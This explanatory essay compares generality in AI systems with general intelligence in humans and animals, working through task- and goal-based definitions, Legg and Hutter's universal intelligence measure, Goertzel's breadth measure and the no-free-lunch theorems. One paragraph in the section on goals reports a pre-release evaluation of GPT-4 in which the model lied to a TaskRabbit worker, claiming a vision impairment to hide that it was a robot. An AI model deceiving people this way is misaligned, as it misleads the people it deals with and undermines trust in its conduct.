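# Generality in AI systems, and how it differs from general intelligence in humans and animals

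## What generality is, and what it is not

Generality is the breadth of situations, tasks or goals that a person, animal or machine can handle. It is distinct from how well they handle any one of them, although everyday talk of "intelligence" doesn't separate the two. Psychologists have studied "general intelligence" for more than a century, mostly to describe how people differ from one another. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) adopted the phrase and mostly use it to describe what one system can do. Applying a result about differences between people to a single machine requires further argument, which people often omit.

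### Three cases

A chess engine beats every human at chess and can do nothing else. A rat can't play chess, but it finds food, shelter and mates in sewers, barns, ships and city parks. A large language model (LLM) is an AI model that developers train on large amounts of text and users instruct in words. A single LLM can translate a letter, write a computer program and answer a question about tenancy law.

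The rat and the LLM are far more general than the chess engine. Capability is a different quantity, the difficulty of the problems a system can solve, and on chess problems the engine has more of it than anyone. The journalist George Musser makes the same distinction in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026). Pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first LLMs were general even though they could barely put a paragraph together. Asked for a sonnet, a recipe or some tax advice, one of those early models would make a poor attempt at each.

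A third quantity is adaptability, which is how little time and effort a system needs to become competent at something it was not prepared for. A rat that falls ill after eating an unfamiliar food once will often avoid that food from then on. The chess engine has almost no adaptability. If knights moved three squares and one instead of two and one, a club player would adjust within a few games, but a programmer would have to change the engine's code.

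LLMs are a difficult case because most of their breadth comes from training done before they are used. A long list of things an LLM can do is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle something absent from that training. Joscha Bach, a veteran of the field whom Musser interviewed, complains that a truly intelligent system should not have to train on the whole Internet. His objection is to how LLMs acquire their competence, and it is compatible with that competence being broad.

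Many definitions blur this last distinction. The engineers' association IEEE, in *Artificial general intelligence*, describes generality as the ability to learn new skills efficiently and apply knowledge in new settings without retraining for each task, which is adaptability. Generality and adaptability probably often go together, since a system that learns quickly will tend to become competent at many things. But a system could also reach the same breadth slowly and at enormous expense, and a definition that merges the two cannot describe such a system.

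### Tasks, goals and environments

A task is a situation together with a standard of success, such as a chess position and winning from it. A goal is the outcome a system is trying to bring about, and it can change while the situation stays the same. A rat in a barn may look for grain when it is hungry and for a hiding place when it is frightened. A user can give an LLM a contract and ask for a summary, then a translation, then the clauses most likely to cause a dispute. A standard chess engine tries to win or, failing that, to draw, while a human teacher in the same position might prefer to keep the game level so that a beginner learns something.

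An environment is everything a system observes and acts on, such as the board and the clock, or the barn and its cats. In formal models, including the one Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter built to define intelligence over all computable environments, the environment also gives the system a reward, a number that measures how well the system is doing. For example, the only reward signal for AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, was whether it won or lost the game, according to *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?* (2021), part of AI100, a long-running Stanford study of AI.

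AlphaGo also shows why it matters whether one calls the method or the resulting program general. AI100 described the method for producing the Go player as general, but not the player itself. DeepMind's later programs in the same line needed far fewer human example games and less knowledge specific to Go, and eventually did not need to be given the rules in advance, but what each program learned was still specific to its game.

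Counting tasks is harder than these examples suggest. Developers first train an LLM to predict the next word of a passage, and under that description it is as specialised as the chess engine. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that this task is special. Predicting text well takes grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world, and once a model has both, people can ask it to do an open-ended range of things. People's other abilities do not depend on language in this way. People with brain damage can lose the ability to speak or understand words and still do mathematics, play chess or compose music. So an LLM and a person might pass the same tests by relying on quite different abilities, and it would be rash to infer that they will also fail in the same places.

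Researchers mostly sample tasks with benchmarks and test batteries. A benchmark is a standard set of problems for scoring AI systems, and it may cover one skill or many. A test battery is a set of tests chosen to cover different abilities. An IQ test, for example, includes vocabulary, arithmetic and puzzles.

### Populations and individuals

Three statistical terms come from psychology. Correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how two sets of scores vary together across a group of test-takers. It is 1 when the scores rise together along a straight line, −1 when one falls steadily as the other rises, and 0 when neither tendency is present. The calculation uses how far each score is above or below the group's average on that test and adjusts for how widely the scores spread, so only differences between test-takers affect the result.

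The positive manifold is the finding that scores on different mental tests all correlate positively across a population. People who do well on vocabulary questions tend to do better than average on arithmetic and mazes, though there are plenty of exceptions.

The general factor, or g, is the single statistical dimension that summarises a positive manifold. The more strongly the tests correlate, the more of the differences between people it accounts for.

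All three are population measures, which can be computed only by comparing many individuals, whereas an individual measure can be computed for a single system alone. In the invented example below, three people take three tests, each scored out of 10 with a pass mark of 5.

| Test-taker | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Mazes | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Ben | 7 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
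| Cara | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Each number in the last column measures one individual and is calculated from that individual's row alone. The correlations between tests are calculated from the columns, across all three individuals. Every pair of tests here correlates at exactly 1, because Ana beats Ben by two points on every test and Ben beats Cara by the same margin. This is a perfect positive manifold, and a single factor accounts for all the differences between the three.

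If the examiner then switches to harder mazes and everyone scores three points lower, the maze scores become 4, 2 and 0, and nobody passes that test any more. Ana and Ben each drop from three passes to two. The correlations remain exactly 1 because the differences between people's scores have not changed. A population can therefore have the strongest possible general factor even though everyone in it fails at the same kind of problem.

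The next example restores the old mazes, keeps Ben, and replaces the other two with specialists. Dora scores 9, 8 and 1, and Emil scores 5, 4 and 9. Vocabulary and mazes now correlate at −1, so the positive manifold is gone. Ben still passes all three tests, with the same scores as before.

If three copies of Ana take the tests instead, all of them pass everything. Their scores don't differ, so there is nothing to correlate, and the correlation formula gives zero divided by zero. This can happen with AI, because a company can run thousands of copies of the same model.

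A person's IQ score is a position relative to other people. A score of 130 puts someone above roughly 98 per cent of the reference group, but it does not count how many things that person can do. If everybody improved equally at everything, and the testers updated the reference group, nobody's IQ would rise.

Individual measures have problems too. The count of passes depends on which three tests and what pass mark someone chose. Cara looks narrow because she passes only one test, but her scores are as even as Ana's, and she would pass all three with a pass mark of 3. The count mixes up how broad she is with how good she is. Separating the two requires knowing how difficult each problem is, which the table doesn't show.

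With AI models, researchers even have some choice over what counts as the population and what counts as an individual. A researcher who wants to correlate benchmark scores can include ten versions of one company's model, or put a chess engine and a calculator among the LLMs, and these choices will change the correlations. It also isn't always clear where one system ends. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, within days of claims that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached human-like generality. OpenAI said that a different, unreleased model generated the proof, and that Astra helped to formalise and verify it. AGI Society, in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), objected that Astra can't necessarily do by itself what several systems can do together.

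### The word in AI

The ambition to make AI general is older than most of the methods. In 1957 Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon began work on a General Problem Solver, which they presented to an international congress in *Report on a general problem-solving program* (1959). They wanted to state every problem as turning one expression into another by a set of allowed rules, so that one program could work on all of them. John McCarthy, in *Generality in Artificial Intelligence*, a 1971 lecture that he wrote up in 1986, judged that it had failed as a general solver, because problems do not generally take that form and such rules cannot easily express most of the knowledge they require. He did credit it as the first system to separate the machinery of goals and subgoals from any particular subject. He also complained that a small addition to the idea behind a program often meant rewriting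 the whole program, and that nobody knew how to build a store of common-sense facts that any program could use. The phrase "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) came later. Mark Gubrud used it in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about future weapons, but it apparently did not catch on. Around 2002 Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book on broadly capable AI, and Legg, who had worked for Goertzel, suggested the same phrase. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that the existing contrast between "strong" and "weak" AI seemed needlessly rude about systems such as the chess computer Deep Blue, which was not weak at the task it attempted, and that "narrow" was a better opposite.

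Goertzel also liked the new name because it echoed the g factor. The echo is unfortunate because it links a label for what one machine can do to a statistic about how people differ (see the table above). He had doubts about the word "general", though, because he thought no real system would ever be totally general, even if some could be more general than others.

AGI is now a contested label for AI with roughly human breadth and level of ability. Stanford HAI's *What is AGI (Artificial General Intelligence)?* defines it as human-level or better ability to learn, reason and apply knowledge across a wide range of tasks, which combines generality, capability and adaptability. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind uses the human mind as his standard, and means a system with the brain's full cognitive range, according to Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*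 (2026). Jensen Huang of the chip company NVIDIA and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that AGI was here, but AGI Society pointed out that neither specified a definition or a test. Agüera y Arcas thinks AGI arrived years earlier, with the first LLMs. Much of this disagreement could remain even if everyone agreed on what Astra can and cannot do.

European lawmakers define generality more in terms of breadth. The EU's AI Act, as quoted in the Bundesnetzagentur's *General-purpose AI models*, defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Regulators use the amount of computation used in training as a rough guide to which models qualify, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* allows that a model above that compute threshold may, in exceptional cases, fall outside the category if it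 lacks significant generality. The definition does not specify how much breadth counts as "significant".

### What the evidence can answer

Different kinds of evidence bear on different questions about generality. Mathematical theory can establish whether any system could be competent at everything, and what a world would have to be like for broad competence to be possible. Correlational studies of people, animals and AI models can establish whether members of a group who do better on one test also tend to do better on others. These studies provide evidence about populations, so they have the limits that Ben's case illustrates.

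For a single system, researchers can plot its success rate against the difficulty of the problems. This difficulty profile can show whether the system solves everything up to some level or fails at easy problems while solving hard ones. Batteries of ability tests and records of real work can show which areas a system covers and which it misses, provided the list of areas is well chosen. Testing adaptability requires experiments with unfamiliar tasks, in which researchers try to make sure that neither evolution nor training nor a programmer has supplied the answer beforehand.

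## Definitions: many tasks or many goals

Researchers disagree about what to count when they measure how broad a system is. Most call a system general if it succeeds at many different tasks, while others call it general if it can pursue many different goals. A machine can have either kind of breadth without the other. People have both, which may be why writers so easily switch between the two definitions.

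### Counting tasks

The best-known definition in terms of tasks is in Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). The paper defines generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance, and grades performance separately by comparing the system with people. Its table has two columns, "narrow" for a clearly scoped task or set of tasks and "general" for a wide range of non-physical tasks. The examples in the table are the paper's own and date from September 2023.

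| Level | Standard | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator | online marketplaces where people do small jobs |
| 1: Emerging | an unskilled person, or somewhat better | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | none yet |
| 3: Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly | none yet |
| 4: Virtuoso | 99th percentile | Deep Blue | none yet |
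| 5: Superhuman | better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | none yet |

A system must reach a level on most cognitive tasks to earn that level in the "general" column. In 2023, ChatGPT wrote short essays and simple code at the competent level, that of a median skilled adult. Morris and colleagues judged it no better than emerging, the level of an unskilled person, at most other tasks, including mathematics, so they rated it "Emerging AGI". A system's breadth therefore depends on the standard used, because ChatGPT covered most cognitive tasks at the lower standard but only a small part of them at the higher one.

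Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the best LLMs were already AGIs because they could handle so many topics, languages and tasks. Morris and colleagues reply that a model that writes code unreliably doesn't yet perform well enough. Unreliability is a good reason to withhold the label AGI, but it doesn't show that the models were narrow.

The percentiles also make the pass mark depend on a population, although the number of tasks a system passes is still an individual measure. Morris and colleagues compare a model's English writing only with that of literate, fluent adults. If those adults became worse writers, a model that hadn't changed could move up a level.

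Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object that generality comes in degrees, and that forecasting a system's impact requires knowing how general it is. They propose five levels above a zero point:

- G.1: the system masters one task, such as a single game, and can't transfer its ability even to close relatives of that task.
- G.2: it masters a closely related set of tasks, such as board games.
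- G.3: it works across domains that need different cognitive abilities, such as linguistic, logical and creative ones.
- G.4: it works across most domains of human cognitive tasks.
- G.5: it can do all human cognitive tasks.

They put AlphaGo at G.1, a Waymo driverless car at G.2, and both ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at G.3.

Their objection holds against the DeepMind table, which has only two columns, but not against the definition behind it, since a range of tasks can be any size. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) makes a smaller change by adding a "broad" column between the two. The five levels also have a gap, because they count kinds of task but not the variety of situations within each kind. A Waymo car and a program that plays a few board games are both rated G.2, even though the car has to cope with roadworks, cyclists, rain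 and other drivers' mistakes.

### Counting goals

Goertzel usually defines a generally intelligent system as one that can pursue many sorts of goals and perform many sorts of tasks, in widely different contexts and environments. He repeats this definition in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023). He has also used a shorter version, "Achieving complex goals in complex environments", which appears in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007). A system with one very complicated goal could satisfy the shorter version but not the longer one.

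Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, say that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent here is anything that observes and acts. François Chollet, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), credits them with condensing some seventy earlier definitions into one sentence. The definition specifies a wide range of environments but not how much the goals have to differ from one another.

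Legg and Hutter's definition leaves open whether a general system serves many purposes or a single goal, and readers have often supplied their own answer. *The Start Button Problem* (Calderonio, 2025) cites Legg and Hutter, together with Goertzel, for the view that a general system serves a variety of purposes. It also includes a definition by David Silver and colleagues in which intelligence serves a single goal, maximising reward.

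### Ten kitchens and ten goals

One challenge that Gary Marcus, a critic of claims about AGI, has set for AI is to work as a competent cook in any kitchen. Morris and colleagues call it a variant of Steve Wozniak's "Coffee Test", in which a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar home. Suppose there are ten kitchens and ten things to do in each, making a grid of a hundred squares. A coffee robot can make coffee in all ten kitchens but do nothing else, while a home robot can do all ten things but only in kitchen 1.

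| Goal | Kitchen 1 | Kitchen 2 | Kitchens 3 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make coffee | both robots | coffee robot | coffee robot |
| Make toast | home robot | neither | neither |
| Wash the pans | home robot | neither | neither |
| Seven other goals | home robot | neither | neither |

If a task is a situation together with a standard of success, each square is a task. Both robots can then do ten tasks, so they tie. If the coffee robot learns to work in an eleventh kitchen, it leads eleven to ten. Counting goals instead puts the home robot ahead ten to one, because the coffee robot has only one goal no matter how many kitchens it can work in.

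In everyday speech, though, "making coffee" is one task wherever it happens. On that usage, the number of tasks equals the number of goals, and the home robot has more of both. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels seem to follow the same usage. The coffee robot would probably be at G.1 and the home robot at G.2.

A robot might have ten goals and work in ten kitchens, but be able to pursue only one goal in each. It makes coffee in the first kitchen, makes toast in the second, washes the pans in the third, and so on. This robot seems to fit Goertzel's longer formulation, but it can't make toast in the first kitchen or coffee in the second. A variety of goals and situations gives a system little generality unless it can also combine them freely.

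The coffee robot isn't trivial either, because in enough different homes it will encounter unlabelled jars, unfamiliar machines, a missing filter and a locked cupboard. Mahmood (2016), in *Some General Aspects of Intelligence*, argues that a goal isn't complex or long-term enough if an agent can achieve it by knowing only a few things. On this view, an agent with a single demanding goal must learn a great deal about its world. Evolution offers a rough parallel, since natural selection shaped animals' bodies and behaviour for reproduction, and these animals can find food, avoid predators and build nests.

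So a system with one fixed goal can cope with a very wide range of situations, but its owner can't use that ability for other goals. The coffee robot can find a mug in an unfamiliar kitchen, but only as a step in making coffee. If its owner asked it to find a mug and put it in the dishwasher, it wouldn't do it.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter turned their sentence into a measure of "universal intelligence":

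**Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)**, adding over every environment μ in the set E.

- π (pi) is the agent, a rule that takes the whole history so far and selects the next action, possibly with some randomness.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward, given the history so far.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer program could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
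- V(π, μ) is the expected reward, meaning the total that agent π would collect in environment μ, averaged over everything that chance might do.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of that environment in the sum.
- Υ (upsilon) is the resulting score.

An environment's weight halves with each extra bit in its description, so a 10-bit description gives a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit description gives about one in a million. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because they want agents that follow Occam's razor to do better on average. Occam's razor is the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

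They illustrate the measure with Deep Blue, which would collect a high reward in the chess environment. But that environment is complex, so it has a small weight, and Deep Blue would do badly in other environments. They compare it with a very basic learner, which keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after each observation, picks the best-looking action nine times out of ten, and otherwise acts at random. This learner would be hopeless at chess, but it would exploit simple regularities in a huge number of simple environments, so its Υ is higher. No program can calculate K for every environment, so Υ is uncomputable, and critics have other objections to it.

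The formula contains no symbol for a goal. Legg and Hutter considered building the goal into the agent, but then each agent would have only one. They also considered telling the agent its goal in words, as one does with people, but this would rule out dogs, cats and any machine without language. They chose instead to have the environment send the agent a reward signal along with observations. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible, but what earns reward differs between environments. They compare this to training an animal, whose goal in a narrow sense is always a treat, though the trainer can make its goal in a broader sense almost anything.

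In this framework, an environment includes both the kitchen and the reward. "Coffee in kitchen 1" and "toast in kitchen 1" are therefore different values of μ, just as "coffee in kitchen 1" and "coffee in kitchen 2" are. The grid becomes a single list of a hundred environments, and the coffee robot and the home robot each succeed in ten of them. Any difference between their scores comes from the lengths of the shortest descriptions of those environments.

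The sum also combines breadth and level of performance into one number. If two environments have equal weight, an agent that collects half the available reward in each gets the same total as an agent that collects all of it in one and none in the other.

### Whether the distinction survives

The list of environments still contains the information about goals, in a sense, because each environment's rule covers both what the agent will observe and what will earn reward. Someone could therefore group environments that behave the same way and differ only in their rewards. Each group would be a column of the kitchen grid. Legg and Hutter's formula does not use this grouping.

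Goertzel defined general intelligence over many goals as well as many environments, first in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010). In the version given in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2021), the agent receives a goal as a separate input, and a goal is a function that assigns rewards to histories. Every environment μ has a weight ν(μ), and every goal g has a weight γ(g, μ) that can depend on the environment, since "boil an egg" makes more sense in a kitchen than in a swimming pool. An agent's "pragmatic general intelligence" is its expected reward, weighted by ν and γ and summed over environments, goals and the lengths of time that suit each goal.

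This restores the grid, but it doesn't settle which robot is more general. With equal weights, each square counts for 1/100 and both robots score 0.1. For a family that will only ever use kitchen 1, that kitchen should have all the weight, so the home robot scores 1 and the coffee robot 0.1. For a café chain that wants only coffee, the scores are reversed.

Goertzel also defines "intellectual breadth" separately, and describes it as largely independent of how good the system is. He uses entropy, a quantity from information theory, to measure how evenly a system's successes are spread over combinations of environment and goal. If they are spread evenly over *n* possibilities, the entropy is the base-2 logarithm of *n*, in bits. His full definition also includes weights and the computing resources used. The following figures are for the case where these are equal throughout. The last row is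 for a robot that can do all ten things in all ten kitchens.

| Robot | Spread over kitchens | Spread over goals | Spread over squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee robot | 3.3 bits | 0 | 3.3 bits |
| Home robot | 0 | 3.3 bits | 3.3 bits |
| Touring robot | 3.3 bits | 3.3 bits | 3.3 bits |
| Complete robot | 3.3 bits | 3.3 bits | 6.6 bits |

Goertzel's measure corresponds to the last column, where three very different robots tie. The other two columns are easy to calculate in his notation, and all three together distinguish the four robots. Oddly, a robot that succeeded one time in a hundred in every square would have a breadth of 6.6 bits by Goertzel's measure, the same as the complete robot. This happens because the measure separates breadth from level, and it is the reverse of the problem with Υ. A pass mark like the one Morris and colleagues use would exclude such a robot, but breadth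 would then depend on the pass mark again.

The distinction is therefore still useful for organising the list, provided that somebody records which entries share a situation and which share a goal. Without that record, nobody can tell what kind of change a system can handle. Goertzel describes a narrow AI as one that typically needs human reprogramming after a small change in its context or in the behaviour people want from it. A change of context, such as moving house, would make the home robot useless, while a change in the desired behaviour, such as wanting toast, would make the coffee robot useless. Nobody could predict either failure from a score of ten out of a hundred for each robot.

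Keeping the situation fixed and changing the goal can also show something about how a system learned. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which argues that advanced AI is extremely dangerous, describes two people who have just moved to a town. Alice memorises the routes to the hardware store, the grocery store and her office. Beth studies a map. They might do equally well on those three trips, and Alice might even be faster. Only a new destination in the same town would show that Beth can go anywhere in it. A new town would test something else, since Beth would have to learn another map.

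### Goals given, inferred and held

When a user tells an LLM to summarise a contract, the user supplies the goal. LLMs seem general largely because people can give them an enormous number of goals in this way. Giving goals like this depends on a shared language. The home robot might be capable of all ten jobs and still do none of them for an owner whose instructions it couldn't understand.

In other cases the system has to infer the goal. A rat in a laboratory gets no instructions, and must discover from the food it receives that the experimenter wants it to press the left lever. Agents in Legg and Hutter's framework are in the same position. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that such a test confounds solving a task with learning what the task is. A rat that fails may be unable to do what the experimenter wants, or may not have found out what that is. People infer goals even when they have instructions.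 An assistant who hears "make this report better" has to work out whether the boss wants it shorter or clearer.

A system can also hold goals of its own, as a hungry rat does when it looks for grain without being asked. Calderonio quotes Andrea Roli and colleagues, who say that a truly general AI would have to identify and refine its own goals without human intervention. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel are less consistent. They say that more general agents set their own objectives, but none of their five levels of generality requires it. They also have a separate scale for the complexity of an agent's goals. An agent at the top of that scale can generate its own goals without limit and interpret vague ones, which puts holding goals and inferring them at the same level.

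It can be hard to tell who supplied a goal. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, the Alignment Research Center tested whether the model could gain power and become hard to shut down. When the model needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots, the testers suggested hiring a person through TaskRabbit. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 reasoned that it should not reveal this and claimed to have a vision impairment. Calderonio considers the episode a good example of what computer scientists mean by generality, because the model applied knowledge from one domain in another to serve its goal. But the testers set the overall goal and nudged the model more than once. The model came up with the excuse itself as a means to that goal, so the excuse is weaker evidence that the model holds goals than it might appear.

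Requiring self-chosen goals would also give strange results. A hospital pharmacist spends most of the day on goals that doctors and patients have set, and this doesn't make her narrow. Rats choose their own goals but have few of them. An LLM is far more general than a rat if we count the goals that someone can successfully give it, but the rat may be ahead if we count only the goals each holds itself, since whether LLMs have any is disputed. It seems better to treat the source of a system's goals as a separate question from how many different goals it can achieve.

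### How to count

All these comparisons assume that tasks and goals can be counted, but most have no natural units. "Make coffee" could be one goal, or it could be separate goals for espresso, filter coffee and Turkish coffee. Counting kitchens has the same problem. If all ten were in identical flats in one building, the coffee robot would have shown only that it can cope with one kind of kitchen.

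The number of tasks a system can contribute to depends on how the tasks are divided. The forum post *Horizontal vs vertical generality* counts how many tasks on a big imagined list something can contribute to. The first three are inventing and deploying a profitable AI system, building a skyscraper, and being a cat, which involves catching mice, mating and raising kittens. A calculator can help with the first two, so it scores 2, while a cat scores 1. If catching mice, mating and raising kittens were listed separately, the cat would score 3 and overtake the calculator. The post also splits tasks into subtasks, but uses them to define another quantity, the share of a task's cognitive work that a system can do by itself. It gives no rule for when a subtask should be listed as a separate task.

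Morris and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They leave undecided which tasks count, what proportion a system has to pass, and whether some tasks should be compulsory. They expect the proportion to be very high but below 100 per cent, since individual people's abilities are also uneven. Nobody could list everything a sufficiently general system can do, so they want a "living" benchmark to which testers keep adding tasks until the remaining failures are too specialised or unusual to matter in practice. Failing a few ordinary tasks that most people can do would be enough to show that a system isn't general. A long run of passes is weaker evidence that it is, because the testers may all have thought of the same sorts of task.

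One way to avoid this problem is to list abilities instead of tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the DeepMind levels, uses a taxonomy to identify the important aspects of human cognition that an AGI should match. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues have defined AGI similarly. These definitions take their units from human psychology. That is reasonable for comparing machines with people, but it leaves out kinds of competence that people lack, and psychologists can split or merge abilities just as tasks can be split or merged.

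Another way is to report several counts separately. One definition collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) calls for a "multidimensional scorecard" with dimensions such as topics, tasks, languages and how well a system takes instruction. A scorecard with separate entries for situations and goals would distinguish the coffee robot from the home robot, though someone would still have to choose the units within each entry.

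Legg and Hutter include every computable environment instead of selecting tasks. Weights then replace selection in determining how much each environment counts, and these weights depend partly on the programming language used to measure Kolmogorov complexity (K).

If Anyone Builds It concludes that there is no mature formal theory of generality. It says that, loosely, a more general intelligence can predict and steer in a wider range of environments, but that nobody knows how to quantify environments and challenges in a way that would make this a formal definition. The word "mature" matters because formal definitions do exist, including Goertzel's and Legg and Hutter's, which the page mentions in a note. Goertzel says that nobody has yet produced a theory of general intelligence that can guide AGI design as precisely as fluid dynamics guides aircraft design. Both formal definitions specify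 how to add up a system's successes once someone has chosen the weights, but neither provides a way of choosing them that everyone would have reason to accept.

Some comparisons don't depend on the choice of task list. If one robot can do everything another can do and more, it won't rank lower, however the tasks are split, merged or weighted. So the complete robot is at least as general as the coffee robot on any list. A rat and an LLM can each do things that the other can't, so ranking them requires choosing a list first.

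## Theory: can any system be fully general?

A fully general system would be competent at every possible task. Mathematicians have proved that no such learner can exist, because any learner's assumptions will suit some tasks and mislead it on others. They have also proved that no single ranking of agents holds over all computable environments. How broad a system can be in practice is a separate question, though people often quote these results as if they limited it.

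### No free lunch

David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known result in 1997. It concerns search, which here means looking for a low value of an unknown function by trying one input after another. A search algorithm uses the values found so far to choose the next input, and never tries the same input twice. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, gives the core of the theorem, which holds for any two search algorithms A and B:

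**Σ E(Φ | f, m, A) = Σ E(Φ | f, m, B)**, adding over every possible function f.

Here m is the number of inputs tried, Φ is any measure of the quality of the values found, and E is the expected score. If all functions count equally, every search algorithm performs the same on average.

Suppose someone is looking for the lowest point in a landscape covered by fog. Averaged over all possible landscapes, walking uphill works as well as walking downhill, even though only walking downhill seems sensible. Nearly all possible landscapes are jumbles in which the height of one spot doesn't help predict the height of the next.

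Wolpert had already published a counterpart for learning in 1996. A learner sees some inputs with their correct labels and has to predict the labels of inputs it hasn't seen. In the smallest useful case, the inputs are three berries (red, blue and black), and the label is "yes" if the berry is safe to eat. The learner sees the labels for red and blue and predicts the one for black. The table compares two learners. The extrapolator predicts "yes" if at least one of the other two berries is safe, and the contrarian predicts the opposite of the extrapolator.

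| Red, blue | Black could be | Extrapolator | Contrarian | Each is right in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | yes or no | yes | no | 1 of 2 |
| yes, no | yes or no | yes | no | 1 of 2 |
| no, yes | yes or no | yes | no | 1 of 2 |
| no, no | yes or no | no | yes | 1 of 2 |

There are eight possible labellings, two for each row. In each row, black is safe in one labelling and unsafe in the other, so any prediction is right once and wrong once. Both learners therefore predict correctly in four of the eight cases, as would a learner with any other rule, which is no better on average than tossing a coin.

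Learners also tie if we count the tasks they pass instead of averaging their scores. Sterkenburg and Grünwald's *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2021) gives the example of someone who predicts each morning whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty, based only on how it was on earlier days. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. Every rule gets all three days right in one history, two days right in three histories, one day right in three histories, and no days right in one history. Suppose a rule passes when it gets at least two days right. Every rule then passes in exactly four histories. If every history counts as a task, all 128 rules are equally general, including the rule that always predicts "tasty".

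The result also applies to choosing between methods. Scientists often use cross-validation, which means holding back some of the data, testing several methods on it and keeping the most accurate. Wolpert imagines a colleague who keeps the least accurate one instead. If all problems count equally, this colleague does just as well on new cases.

### Weighting the possibilities

The usual reply is that some labellings are more likely than others. If all labellings in the berry example were equally likely, red and blue berries would never provide any information about black ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Suppose instead that the two labellings in which all three berries have the same label have a probability of 1/4 each, and the other six have 1/12 each. The extrapolator is then right two-thirds of the time and the contrarian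 one-third.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, develop this reply using the length of the shortest program that produces a set of labels. Almost no possible set of labels has a description much shorter than the labels themselves. For a random string of 1,000 yes/no labels, the chance of saving even 20 bits is less than one in 500,000. Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the labels of real image collections and many real tables of data, and most shrank far more than random labels would.

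They also trained networks designed for pictures on tables of data about airline delays and what people click on, rearranged as images. Although the arrangement had no spatial meaning, they derived guarantees that accounted for most of the networks' accuracy on new data. They conclude that real problems from very different fields share a kind of simplicity, and that one flexible learner biased towards simple answers can work on many of them.

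Wolpert uses equal weights on all problems as a tool for comparing algorithms, not as a claim about the world. In his formula, an algorithm's performance depends on how well it matches the problems it actually gets. But he insists that unequal weights alone don't favour any particular algorithm. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) likewise note in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* that every algorithm still does equally well under some unequal weightings. For example, red and blue berries might nearly always be safe, while black ones are safe half the time, whether or not the others are safe. These weights are very unequal, but no learner can use them to predict whether black berries are safe.

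So the reply needs evidence that the learner tends to find the kinds of regularities that real problems have. Wolpert complains that earlier attempts to answer him with Kolmogorov complexity just assumed a preference for short programs. Goldblum and colleagues offer better evidence by measuring real data sets and networks. Their sample may make the world look somewhat more regular than it is, since people tend to collect and publish data in which they expect to find a pattern.

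A weaker theorem holds without equal weights. Sterkenburg and Grünwald say that for every learner that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other learner does well. For example, if red and blue berries are safe and black ones are poisonous, the extrapolator fails and a learner that always predicts "no" succeeds. The theorem rules out full generality, but a learner's failures could all be in situations that hardly ever occur.

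Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that many standard algorithms need both data and a model, which is a set of assumptions that a person chooses for the problem. The same algorithm can then work in many fields, but part of that breadth comes from the person choosing suitable assumptions for each problem.

### No universal scale

Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence avoids equal weights by giving more weight to simple environments, meaning those with short descriptions. But no program can calculate these weights in general. If one could, a short program could go through all strings in order and print the first whose shortest description is longer than a million bits. That program would itself be a description of the string far shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction.

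The agent with the highest possible score is Hutter's AIXI. It considers every computable environment, weights each by its simplicity and its fit with what has happened so far, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, but *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that ordinary programs can come arbitrarily close to its score. Such a program only needs a table of what AIXI would do for a finite number of initial steps, because later rewards count for less and less in the paper's version of the measure. The proof shows that the table exists but gives no way of filling it in.

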